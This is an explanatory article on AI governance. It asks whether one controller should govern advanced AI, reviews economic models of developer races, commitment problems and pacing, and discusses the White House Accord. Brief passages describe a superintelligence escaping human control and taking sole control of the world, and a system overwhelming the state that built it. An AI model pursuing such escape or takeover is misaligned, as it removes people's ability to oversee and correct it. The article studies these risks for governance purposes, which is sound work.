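# Should a Single Entity Govern AI? Competition Between Developers and the Problem of Guaranteeing Long-Term Human Interests

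## The question and the terms it uses

Whether one body should control the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a question in AI governance, the field that studies the rules and institutions under which people build and use AI. Several companies now build the most capable systems, and they compete for customers, investors and researchers. Competition gives each company a reason to work faster and check its systems less than it would if the others also held back. A single body in charge would not face this pressure, but it would also have no rival to stop it, so perhaps nobody could hold it to a promise that AI will go on serving people in general.

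The question matters more for AI than for most industries because of how capable AI may become. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable than that, perhaps as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or fieldmice. A chess program on a phone already beats every human player, but only at chess. A superintelligence would have a similar lead in nearly all intellectual work, including scientific research, military planning and persuasion, so whoever directed it might be able to overrule everyone else.

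### What "a single entity" can mean

A controller is the company, state, international body or AI system that makes the decisions about building and using the most capable AI. Single-entity control exists when no rival can match or stop the controller. This is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, and a moral code that enforces itself everywhere. The moral code falls outside single-entity control because it has nobody in charge who could make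 or break a promise.

Proposals for "a single AI project" often describe something much smaller than single-entity control. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) imagines a firm called AGI Corp that sells shares around the world, has its host government's favour and buys up its competitors. Such a firm might have no commercial rivals left, but the host government could still forbid a product or halt development altogether. The firm would have single-entity control only if it became more powerful than its host state.

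American debates about a single entity usually envisage a national project, often by analogy with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought expects that merging all Western development into one project would reduce racing between Western developers but leave a Chinese project as a rival. The national project would have strict single-entity control only if it gained a lead so large that no other country could catch up or resist. Rendall and colleagues take that possibility seriously, arguing that a state with a decisive advantage in superintelligence could move international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy".

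The usual models for a single international body are CERN, the physics laboratory that many states fund together, and Intelsat, which began as a consortium of countries running communications satellites. For such a body to be a single entity in the strict sense, members would have to give up their own frontier projects, meaning those that build the most capable AI, and the body would need the means to prevent outsiders from starting one. Otherwise, it would be another competitor alongside national and corporate laboratories.

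An AI system acting for itself could also end up in charge. If a superintelligence escaped human control and nobody could switch it off or build its equal, it would have single-entity control in the full sense, whether or not any human had agreed to this. The economist Henry Thompson (2025) analyses a case of this kind in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* and argues that the system's stake in what humans produce would restrain it.

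Having one regulator over many developers is different from single-entity control, though people often confuse the two. A regulator sets limits, but the companies still choose what to build within them, and they keep the expertise and the motive to expose one another's malpractice or to fight the regulator in court. But a world regulator that could close any developer and defeat any challenge to its own authority would meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

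### Alignment, and with whom

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people want it to pursue, which raises the question of which people. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals regardless of the effect on others, from social alignment, in which it takes into account the welfare of everybody it affects. They give the example of Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. Mark learns that it is also driving political polarisation, but he changes nothing. The system does what Mark wants, so it is directly aligned but not socially aligned. Better engineering would not help, because the conflict is between Mark and everybody else. Korinek and Balwit therefore assign social alignment largely to governance, by which they mean the laws, norms and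 markets that mediate between individual and group goals.

This distinction matters a lot when a single entity controls AI. A superintelligence in perfect direct alignment with its controller would serve long-term human interests, meaning what is good for people in general over generations, only as far as the controller did. The United States, for example, has about 4.2 percent of the world's population, according to Bostrom's 2025 paper, so even an American national project under full democratic control would leave the other 95.8 percent without ownership or influence.

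Having many controllers does not guarantee long-term human interests either. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning each AI system with its own user will not prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge. But with many separate systems, one can fail without causing everything else to fail. With one AI system in charge, alignment "has to be single shot", as *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) puts it, meaning that there is only one chance to get it right.

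### Races and promises

A race dynamic is the pressure on each competitor to go faster, or take more risk, because others may get ahead. When a big story breaks, for example, each newspaper editor would like another day to check the facts, but they all print that night because a rival might. The resulting errors damage readers' trust in the whole press. This can happen even if no editor is reckless and each would prefer that they all wait.

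A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because breaking it would be impossible or would do too much harm to whoever made it. For example, a borrower who pledges a house as security will lose it if they stop paying, so the bank doesn't have to judge the borrower's character. Without courts to enforce the pledge, even an honest borrower's promise would reassure the bank much less, and many people could not borrow at all. Hammond and colleagues list the difficulty of making such commitments as one of seven risk factors when advanced AI systems deal with one another and with people.

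Time inconsistency arises when a promise is worth making now but will not be worth keeping later. The standard account comes from the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, whose *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gives the example of a flood plain where, for society's sake, nobody should build. The government could announce that it will never pay for dams and levees there, and people would stay away if they believed it. But they can see that once enough houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do. So they build, and the army's engineers then build the dams and levees. This happens even though the government has good goals that everyone shares and that never change, because the best decision before the houses exist differs from the best decision afterwards, and everybody knows it. A law against building there would solve the problem by taking the later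 decision out of the government's hands.

### The argument against a single controller

With these terms the main objection to single-entity control fits into four steps:

1. Single-entity control removes outside enforcement. Nobody remains who could punish the controller for breaking a promise, or replace it.
2. The controller's interests can change, and so can the people who hold office in it.
3. Others have no good reason to believe a promise that nobody can enforce, if the one who made it may come to gain by breaking it.
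4. Therefore a sole controller's promise does not assure long-term human interests.

The first premise is nearly true by definition. With a singleton, "all the eggs are in one basket", as Bostrom puts it in a 2005 note. He points out that when an ordinary state ruins its economy, competitors may overtake it, other states may intervene, some of its people may leave, and more successful societies may inspire reform. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures.

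The definition allows for enforcement from within a singleton, by courts, legislatures or voters. Forethought doubts that these checks would hold in a centralised project, because they would depend on policy rather than competitive survival and so would be easier to reverse. The Manhattan Project gives some support to this doubt. The United States was a democracy throughout, but hardly any elected officials could have checked what the project was doing. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that it existed, and Harry Truman, then vice president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt's death.

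Turnover is enough to support the second premise. Officials retire, lose elections and die, and over generations a human institution passes to successors who never made the original promise and may not share the aims behind it. People usually defend the premise with the stronger claim that power corrupts. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay that describes itself as deliberately one-sided, compares a successful centralised project to Tolkien's ring, which tempts and corrupts whoever wields it.

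Time inconsistency strengthens the argument only up to a point. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004) gives the example of a government that promises a tax cut to encourage investment, then withdraws it once the investments have been made. Developers or states that gave up their own AI projects in return for a controller's promise would be in the investors' position, because they would already have given up what the controller wanted from them. However, the governments in Kydland and Prescott's examples abandon their plans in order to benefit the public. A truly benevolent controller might do the same, and the harm would then be mostly that wary people had refused good bargains. A broken promise would injure the people it was meant to protect only if the controller also wanted something different from what is good for them, or misjudged what that is.

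Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Critics reply that a controller's self-interest, as in Thompson's model, or good character could make its conduct predictable without an enforcer. The conclusion is only that nobody could be sure in advance that a controller would behave well. It could still be true if the controller behaved well for centuries, and it does not imply that competition would assure long-term human interests any better.

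### The argument for a single controller

The case in favour starts from the danger that developers create for one another:

1. Developers share a danger. A catastrophe that began at one of them would hit them all.
2. Each developer gains by arriving early but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds.
3. So each goes faster than all of them would choose together.
4. One decision-maker for all of them would count more of the danger, and would lose nothing to a rival by slowing down.
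5. Therefore one decision-maker would go more slowly, and with less risk.

The economist Li Gan builds a formal model on the first three premises. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the term "hazard externality" for the part of the danger that falls on others and that a developer therefore leaves out of its own calculations.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are three developers, and that speeding up gives a developer a gain of 2 but adds danger that does 1 unit of harm to each of the three. Each developer speeds up because its own gain of 2 exceeds the harm of 1 to itself. When all three do so, each gains 2 but suffers a harm of 3. A single decision-maker would reject each speed-up because the total harm of 3 exceeds the gain of 2. The outcome is even worse if the gain comes only from getting ahead of the others, because it disappears when everyone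 speeds up, while the harm of 3 remains.

If the gain rises from 2 to 4, the single decision-maker approves because 4 exceeds 3, even if the same danger would cause a loss of 100 to the rest of the world. This is why the fourth premise is worded "more of the danger" and not "all of it". Gan's benchmark is a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every developer at once. It too serves the developers' joint interest but leaves out losses to everyone else. A controller that answered only to its shareholders, or only to one country's voters, would also leave out a great deal.

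Gan's benchmark also keeps the developers separate. A treaty or a regulator could in principle impose the common rule, so the five steps support coordination in general. They support single-entity control only if weaker arrangements would fail. Bostrom makes a version of that claim when he says that some coordination problems, including dangerous arms races, may be unsolvable in a world with many independent agencies at the top.

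A sole controller might end the race, but the chance of becoming the sole controller is also a reason to race harder. Rendall and colleagues warn that the possibility of taking over the world by reaching superintelligence first could set off an intense arms race. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* gives a reason to join such a race, since if only one system will be in charge, those who know how to align it must build it first. The argument for a sole controller therefore supports one already in place more than it supports anyone's attempt to become one.

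The arguments for and against a controller can both be sound because they address different problems. The first is mainly about how fast people develop AI, and the second is about what the controller does with its power once it no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

### The position in December 2026

As of December 2026, no single entity controls AI. Several companies in the United States build the most capable systems, companies in China are some months behind, and no body has authority over all of them. Bostrom noted in 2025 that no international organisation ran a frontier project and that no national government was publicly known to run one. The closest the American companies have come to a shared arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. It commits them to safety controls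 and audits, but as Gan points out, it sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development, and no Chinese company signed it. American politicians and executives speak of a race with China, although Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Some in the industry object to proposals to slow down because a company that holds back its research may lose its lead to a rival.

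## Why competing developers move faster than they would together

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early formal model of this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

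Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anybody is, itself included. If a team trims its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by the amount trimmed divided by μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s times e to it. But with n teams it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance at

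s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half and run a 50 percent risk of disaster. Five teams run an 80 percent risk. Lowering enmity to 0.5 takes the risk to zero with two teams and to 60 percent with five.

The teams gain nothing from this danger, because they all trim safety by the same amount and the most capable team wins, as it would have if everyone had taken full precautions. But each team still trims safety because it could lose if it were the only careful one.

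Knowing more about teams' capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, so that differences in capability matter more than above. The risk is zero when nobody knows any team's capability, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and 42 percent when everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. But Armstrong and colleagues found that when enmity and μ are both low, full openness can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

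Adding teams also raises the risk in most cases, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent. Only weak teams take risks in this situation, and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

In this model, the only disadvantage of taking precautions is falling behind in the race, so a team without rivals would take every precaution. A real developer without rivals would still have a reason not to wait, because waiting would delay its profits. The model also does not include time, so it cannot be used to estimate how much competition shortens development.

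### A model with a clock

Gan's model of the hazard externality adds the losses from waiting and a timeline. It follows several developers through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power, or compute, among three uses. In the baseline scenario, 45 percent serves customers, 50 percent goes to capability research, which trains stronger models, and 5 percent goes to safety research. Compute doubles every six months whatever the developers do, and stronger models speed up research. At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the second half of the capability gain happens in about the last three months.

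The catastrophe is a loss of human control over AI. Gan measures the danger as a hazard, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time. In an example from the companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a hazard of 1 percent per month adds up to 0.12 over twelve months, so the catastrophe has roughly an 11 percent chance of happening within the year.

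Part of the hazard comes from using a model of a given capability, and it grows with every month of use. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. Knowledge from safety research lowers both parts. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts all later hazard by almost two-thirds.

Slowing down therefore lets developers reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but they also spend more months at each level with a dangerous system in use. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay the "value of a month", or V. A V of 1 percent means that another month of delay lowers cumulative hazard by 0.01. In the baseline, V is high when developers are racing and falls as they slow down, because by then safety knowledge has removed much of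 the danger.

If the takeoff period ends without a catastrophe, every developer keeps a business of a certain value, and one of them also wins a commercial prize. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning the prize. In the baseline, a developer that arrives a year ahead of two rivals that arrive together has a 55 percent chance, compared with one in three if all three arrive at the same time. A catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's business and the prize.

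### When another month of delay is worth it

Under a common rule, every developer arrives a month later and nobody's odds of winning change. The delay costs them only r, the discount rate, which is the proportion of value that they lose by receiving it a month later. Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month, or 3 percent a year. The developers' joint interest therefore favours another month of delay as long as

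V ≥ r

A developer that delays alone faces a different calculation. Call the number of developers N. Each is the source of one Nth of the total hazard, so a month's delay at one of them lowers the hazard by only V/N. The developer still pays the full cost r, and it also loses ground in the contest for the prize. The second loss depends on two further quantities:

- κ (kappa) measures how strongly the contest rewards arriving early. In the baseline it is 0.075, which means that each month's head start raises a developer's odds against a rival by roughly 7.5 percent.
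- π (pi) is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain, and here has nothing to do with circles. It is one half in the baseline with three developers.

The loss of ground costs the developer κ(N − 1)π/N of its expected value. It will delay only if its part of the benefit covers both costs:

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying through by N gives the racing developer's condition:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

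With three developers, arriving a month late lowers a developer's chance of the prize from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent. This lowers its expected value by 2.5 percent, ten times the 0.25 percent lost to discounting, for a total loss of 2.75 percent. Since the developer's own delay removes only a third of V, it accepts another month of delay only if V is at least 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, 0.25 percent would be enough.

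Gan calls this minimum value of V a hurdle. The table shows how the hurdle and its consequences change with the number of developers if the prize and the value of each business stay the same. The first row follows from setting N to 1 and also applies to any number of developers under a common rule.

| Developers | Hurdle for one more month of delay | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
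|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

In this scenario, going from two developers to one would lower the probability of catastrophe more than all the other steps combined. Merging four developers into two would lower it by 28 percentage points, and merging the remaining two would lower it by another 47.

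The 69-month figure should be read with caution because it depends on compute doubling every six months, until it is nearly 3,000 times larger. Without that growth, developers who spend only 0.06 percent of their compute on capability research would make almost no progress. Investors seem unlikely to keep paying for that growth while research almost stands still.

A foreign rival could also cut the delay short. If the common rule may delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the best that three developers can do is a takeoff period of 30 months with a 47 percent probability of catastrophe. That is far below 75 percent but still far above 6 percent. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyses the separate problem of whether countries could agree to restrain themselves.

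### The contest and the hazard externality

A racing developer faces a higher hurdle than it would under a common rule for two reasons. Each developer ignores the harm that its speed does to the others' businesses (the hazard externality), and each can improve its own odds of winning the prize by hurrying, although one of them will win it whatever they do (the contest). In the three-developer baseline, the hurdle is 8.3 percent, of which discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points, the hazard externality 0.5 and the contest 7.5.

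Gan tests how much of the risk comes from the contest by removing one force at a time. If a lottery awarded the prize regardless of arrival dates, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent. A common rule would then lower it to 6 percent. On this calculation, the contest accounts for 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule.

The contest's share of the gap is smaller in the opposite order. If each developer counted all of the hazard from its own research but still competed for the prize, the probability would fall from 75 to 33 percent. The contest then accounts only for the remaining drop from 33 to 6 percent, which is 39 percent of the total. Averaged over both orders, its share is 65 percent.

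The order matters because the two forces multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the harm needs three times as large a benefit to justify any given sacrifice, including worse odds in the contest. Neither force alone could make developers race at the assumed speed. They would put 0.33 percent of their compute into capability research without the contest and 3.1 percent without the hazard externality, compared with 50 percent when both operate.

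The split also depends on how dangerous AI is. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20 percent when he removes it second. The average is 44 percent, which makes the hazard externality the larger part. The figure of over 90 percent is therefore a poor guide to what drives competition between real companies. It is safer to conclude that addressing either the contest or the externality would help a great deal.

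### What slows the race

One developer's restraint helps, but much less than a common rule. If one of the three slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their capability research from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This is 27 percent of the improvement from applying the same limit to all three. The proportion is similar for milder restraint. If one developer cuts its research to 10 percent of compute, the probability falls to 68 percent, while a rule holding all three to 10 percent would lower it to 52 percent.

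Rivals slow down here because, with one competitor almost out of the running, each of the other two already has about an even chance of the prize, and another month's head start is worth slightly less. This result depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, if the prize were worth less than three times the value of one business, rivals would speed up in response to a small act of restraint by one developer. The baseline prize is exactly three times that value, so a small act of restraint has no effect on the others.

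A joint pledge to slow down would not help without enforcement, because each developer would still gain by moving faster than the agreed pace, and this same incentive causes the race.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence doesn't change any developer's hurdle, because it lets each company choose its own speed. Gan concludes that in the model the Accord will not slow the race, although its audits could still reduce the danger by making companies put more into safety. If every developer had to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. Developers would offset part of the extra safety by raising capability research to the maximum of 75 percent. Adding a common rule on speed to the same safety effort would lower the probability to about 4 percent.

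Developers would respond the same way to audits that made safety research more productive. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and developers kept the same pace, the probability would fall to 63 percent. But developers would speed up because each month of racing would be less dangerous, so the probability would fall only to 66 percent.

In the model, only open source slows developers to the common rule's pace without anyone limiting them. Every developer must publish all of its capability findings immediately, so they all work from a shared frontier. Nobody can get ahead, which ends the contest. The hazard externality also disappears, because each developer's research moves everyone's arrival date and everyone's danger in the same proportion.

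This result matters for the choice between one controller and many because it suggests that private leads cause the race, and that several owners could exist without one. But the conditions are demanding, because a delay in publishing gives a developer a temporary head start and withheld findings give it a lasting one. The model also doesn't account for published findings reaching foreign rivals. And because Gan models catastrophe as a loss of control, the calculation leaves out the added danger from people who might use the published findings to do harm.

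### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan presents the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. Several come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post that calls its proposals tentative. The 18 months and the 75 percent are from its worked example, as is the judgement that strict limits on each company's risk would lower the probability to 40 percent. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and uses it to calculate how productive safety research must be.

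The racing speed is also an assumption. Gan has no measurement of how strongly the market rewards a head start, so the model assumes that three racing developers put half of their compute into capability research and sets κ at the value that makes this their best choice. The model therefore attributes to the contest all of the speed that discounting and the hazard externality cannot explain. If companies hurry for some other reason, such as overconfidence or investor pressure, the model would attribute that speed to the contest too.

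The assumed division of compute is not drastically different from what is known. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan compares it with figures from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026, and paying customers accounted for at most 27 to 38 percent of its compute spending. The scenario assigns customers 45 percent, so it may understate how much goes into research.

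No value of κ produces the assumed race when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because each month with a dangerous system in use then carries more hazard, and hurrying through avoids more of it. But if κ stays at its baseline value and the takeoff period is 12 months, developers race even harder and put 95 percent of their compute into capability research.

The calculation also fails when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, because discounting and the hazard externality would then push developers past the assumed speed even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, which are below that threshold. Gan replies that the model's figure should be higher than these estimates because it is conditional on a full-speed takeoff. That is reasonable, but the right figure could still be 15 percent or 75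 percent, and the contest's share of the gap differs greatly between the two.

The most important assumption may be that time makes AI safer. If safety research produced no knowledge, V would be negative at every speed in the baseline. Delay would only prolong the exposure, and neither racing developers nor a common rule would choose to slow down. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research buys. Anyone who thinks safety research achieves little until the dangerous systems exist should expect less from both a common rule and a single controller.

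Developers in the model also choose one research share and keep it throughout the race, so they cannot react to each other. In a model by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, two firms can react to each other, and a high enough risk stops the race.

These objections do not change the direction of the effect. As long as there is more than one developer and each has something to gain by arriving first, a racing developer's hurdle is higher than that of a common rule. If V also rises with speed over the relevant range, the developers move faster than they would choose to together, though how much faster is still unknown.

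### More developers or more resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between safety and speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry shifts resources from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

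In Gan's model, by contrast, each developer keeps its own compute when another joins, so the industry's total compute grows. If each new developer also adds its own full share of danger, the existing ones may slow down a little. The total danger still rises with each addition in the cases Gan calculates, from one developer up to five. The agreement between the two models is reassuring because they rest on opposite assumptions about resources.

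Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though the winner can expect a net loss from reaching AGI. Suppose AGI is equally likely to bring the winner a gain of 100 or to cause a catastrophe that means a loss of 150 for every firm. The winner can expect to lose 25 on average, so all the firms would be better off if nobody built it. But a firm that drops out while a rival continues can expect to lose 75, because it shares the risk of catastrophe and has no chance of the gain. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda says such firms would still race "because other firms are racing."

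A company that would prefer a slower race has good reason to ask for a rule that binds everyone and to keep racing until it gets one. This helps to explain why the heads of AI companies call for regulation while spending billions of dollars on the race. Outsiders often see this as hypocrisy, and sometimes it may be.

If governments give each firm more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but whether a catastrophe becomes more likely depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, the extra resources can leave more for safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which would concentrate the industry but far less than putting a single entity in control. The researchers also see a case for a government project that puts safety ahead of speed, because private firms might respond by becoming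 more cautious.

They are more hopeful than Gan about restraint by one company. They expect that if a company credibly commits to investing more in safety and moving more slowly, its competitors will slow down too. In Gan's model, competitors also slow down when the restraint is large, but only partly. In both models the commitment has to be believable, and a company that could quietly speed up again would have trouble convincing its competitors.

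Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, attribute the pressure to release early to the advantage of being first. In their model, two firms can each release a possibly unsafe system immediately or spend a period testing it. When tests are perfectly accurate and an immediate release would lose money on average, the firms' combined profit is highest if both test first. Yet both may release immediately, because the first to market keeps more of the customers. This is more likely when the two systems are built in similar ways, because if one firm's system is safe, its rival's probably is too, and a firm that waited would then face an established competitor.

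### What a sole owner would still leave out

A sole owner would have no contest to win and no other developers to harm, so its hurdle in Gan's model is r, the same as under a common rule. This is the strongest formal support for putting one body in charge. However, that hurdle still leaves out the public's losses from a catastrophe and customers' gains from having better AI sooner.

The omission could be very large. Suppose that a catastrophe would harm the public 99 times as much as the owner, and that the public would gain nothing from having AI earlier. Counting everybody's losses would make each month of delay a hundred times as valuable, so the hurdle should be 0.0025 percent a month instead of 0.25 percent. The owner would stop delaying far too soon. But if earlier AI would save many lives, the right pace might be closer to the owner's choice, or even faster.

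Choi and colleagues work out when a monopolist's timing would match what is best for society. Measure everything against the profit from a safe system, so that this profit equals 1. Let C be the benefit to consumers from a safe system, D the total harm from an unsafe one, and L the part of that harm for which the firm must pay. The monopolist's incentives match society's only if

L = D / (1 + C)

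Suppose that consumers gain 4, an unsafe system does harm of 100, and the monopolist would have to pay 10 of it. If the only choice is whether to release the system as it is, the monopolist will do so whenever the chance that it is unsafe is below about 9 percent. Release would benefit society only if that chance were below about 5 percent. Between these two figures, the monopolist releases a system that it should have held back, even though it has no competitors. Raising its liability from 10 to 20 would correct the problem. If consumers gained 19 instead of 4, the monopolist would hold back systems that were worth the risk.

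Liability can do this for an ordinary monopolist because a court can make it pay damages, but a controller that nobody could stop would pay them only if it chose to.

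## When competitors hold back: models and experiments

If competitors slowed down voluntarily, ending the race would not require a single controller. They would have a selfish reason to slow down if a disaster at one of them would ruin them all. In Gan's model that reason is too weak, partly because developers cannot react to each other during the race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time.

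Each firm sets its speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the progress it has made so far. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can cope with, and it rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. If g is one half, firms moving at half speed keep pace with it. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the hazard usually grows the further that firm is above the threshold. A pause doesn't end the danger immediately, because existing systems stay above the threshold until it catches up.

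In the model, progress costs a firm nothing. Progressing at full speed makes the firm's profit grow at a rate α, while a rival's progress at full speed lowers that growth rate by a smaller amount, β. In Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, α is 2 and β is 1, so a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 if it progresses at full speed while its rival makes no progress, and at a rate of 1 if both progress at full speed.

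### Racing, pacing and the three regions

Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are level race until they reach the threshold and then move along it at speed g. If they are a little above it, they pause. If they are far above it, they race, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. When one firm is ahead, the follower races to close the gap and the leader decides how much further to go before it waits, so a leader that paces gives up its lead.

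A strategy is stable if neither firm could do better by changing its behaviour. Which strategy is stable depends on how the hazard from racing compares with the growth firms give up by pacing. If both firms pace, each firm's profit grows (1 − g)(α − β) more slowly than if both raced. If only one paces, it loses more, (1 − g)α, because its own progress slows and its rival's does not. These two amounts divide the possible hazard levels into three regions. The hazard in the table is the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make a race as costly as the real, changing hazard does.

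| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½ | Stable strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two borders | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

If time is measured in years, a hazard of 0.5 means about a 39 percent chance of disaster within a year, and a hazard of 1 means about 63 percent. Fudenberg and Koh chose these values for illustration, not as forecasts. In their model, profit alone restrains firms only when the danger is large compared with the potential growth. These firms ignore harm to the public, and they would hold back sooner if they counted some of it.

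In the middle region both firms would be better off pacing, but either pacing or racing can persist. In one example the effective hazard is 0.9, and a firm with a small lead is exactly at the threshold. If its rival will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3448 for each unit of its starting profit by racing throughout. Slowing down until the rival draws level and then racing again earns it 0.3396, which reduces its earnings by about 1.5 percent. If the rival instead follows the pacing strategy, with the same hazard and available profits, the same slowdown leads both firms to permanent safety.

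Two firms could hold each other to the safe pace by threatening to race forever after any breach. The threat is credible if the hazard never rises above (1 − g)α, because racing is then each firm's best reply to a racing rival. Under that condition, the threat works whenever permanent pacing is worth more to each firm than permanent racing. This requires no controller, but each firm must be able to see what the other is doing.

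Even when the danger is high, the pacing strategy does not lead to safety from every starting point, because the leader keeps racing if capabilities are already far above the threshold. Restraint is therefore easier to begin early. Faster safety progress and greater patience both favour pacing. However, if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even when safety improves almost as fast as firms can advance capabilities.

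### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

AI companies often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh model this by letting a firm see its rival's progress only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed lag L. A firm that secretly races for that long gains a lead of (1 − g)L before the other can respond. With g at one half and a lag of six months, the lead equals three months of work at full speed. The rival can then race too but cannot remove the lead. With β at 1, until a disaster happens, the cheat's profit stays about 28 percent higher than if the rival had raced from the start.

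Firms do not pace at any lag when the danger is low, and they can pace at every lag when it is high. In between, they can pace only if the lag is short enough. With the same α, β and g, a discount rate of 3 and a hazard that is constant above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a longest tolerable lag of about ten weeks if the hazard is 0.7 and about seven months if it is 0.9.

Firms can therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an outside evaluator inside the company, such as METR, which tests advanced AI systems. Armstrong and colleagues found, by contrast, that knowing more about rivals usually makes a race more dangerous. But the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to a breach, so they can learn only how close the race is.

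The version with a lag leaves out the danger that a hidden model could cause a disaster before its developer deploys it. With that danger added, secret racing would be riskier for everyone, including the developer that cheats.

### Rival states and the trust dilemma

Governments have a further reason to race, since the loser might have to submit to the winner. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing even if the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and states care above all about their own survival. A state that saw its rival close to success might attack the rival's data centres. A system that could overwhelm great powers would also threaten the state that built it if it escaped control, and the few people who directed it could overthrow their own government. A state that takes these dangers seriously would prefer that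 nobody built such a system.

Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each state does best by holding back if the other holds back and racing if the other races. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On these figures, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. If the payoff for racing alone rose from 2 to more than 10, the situation would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does.

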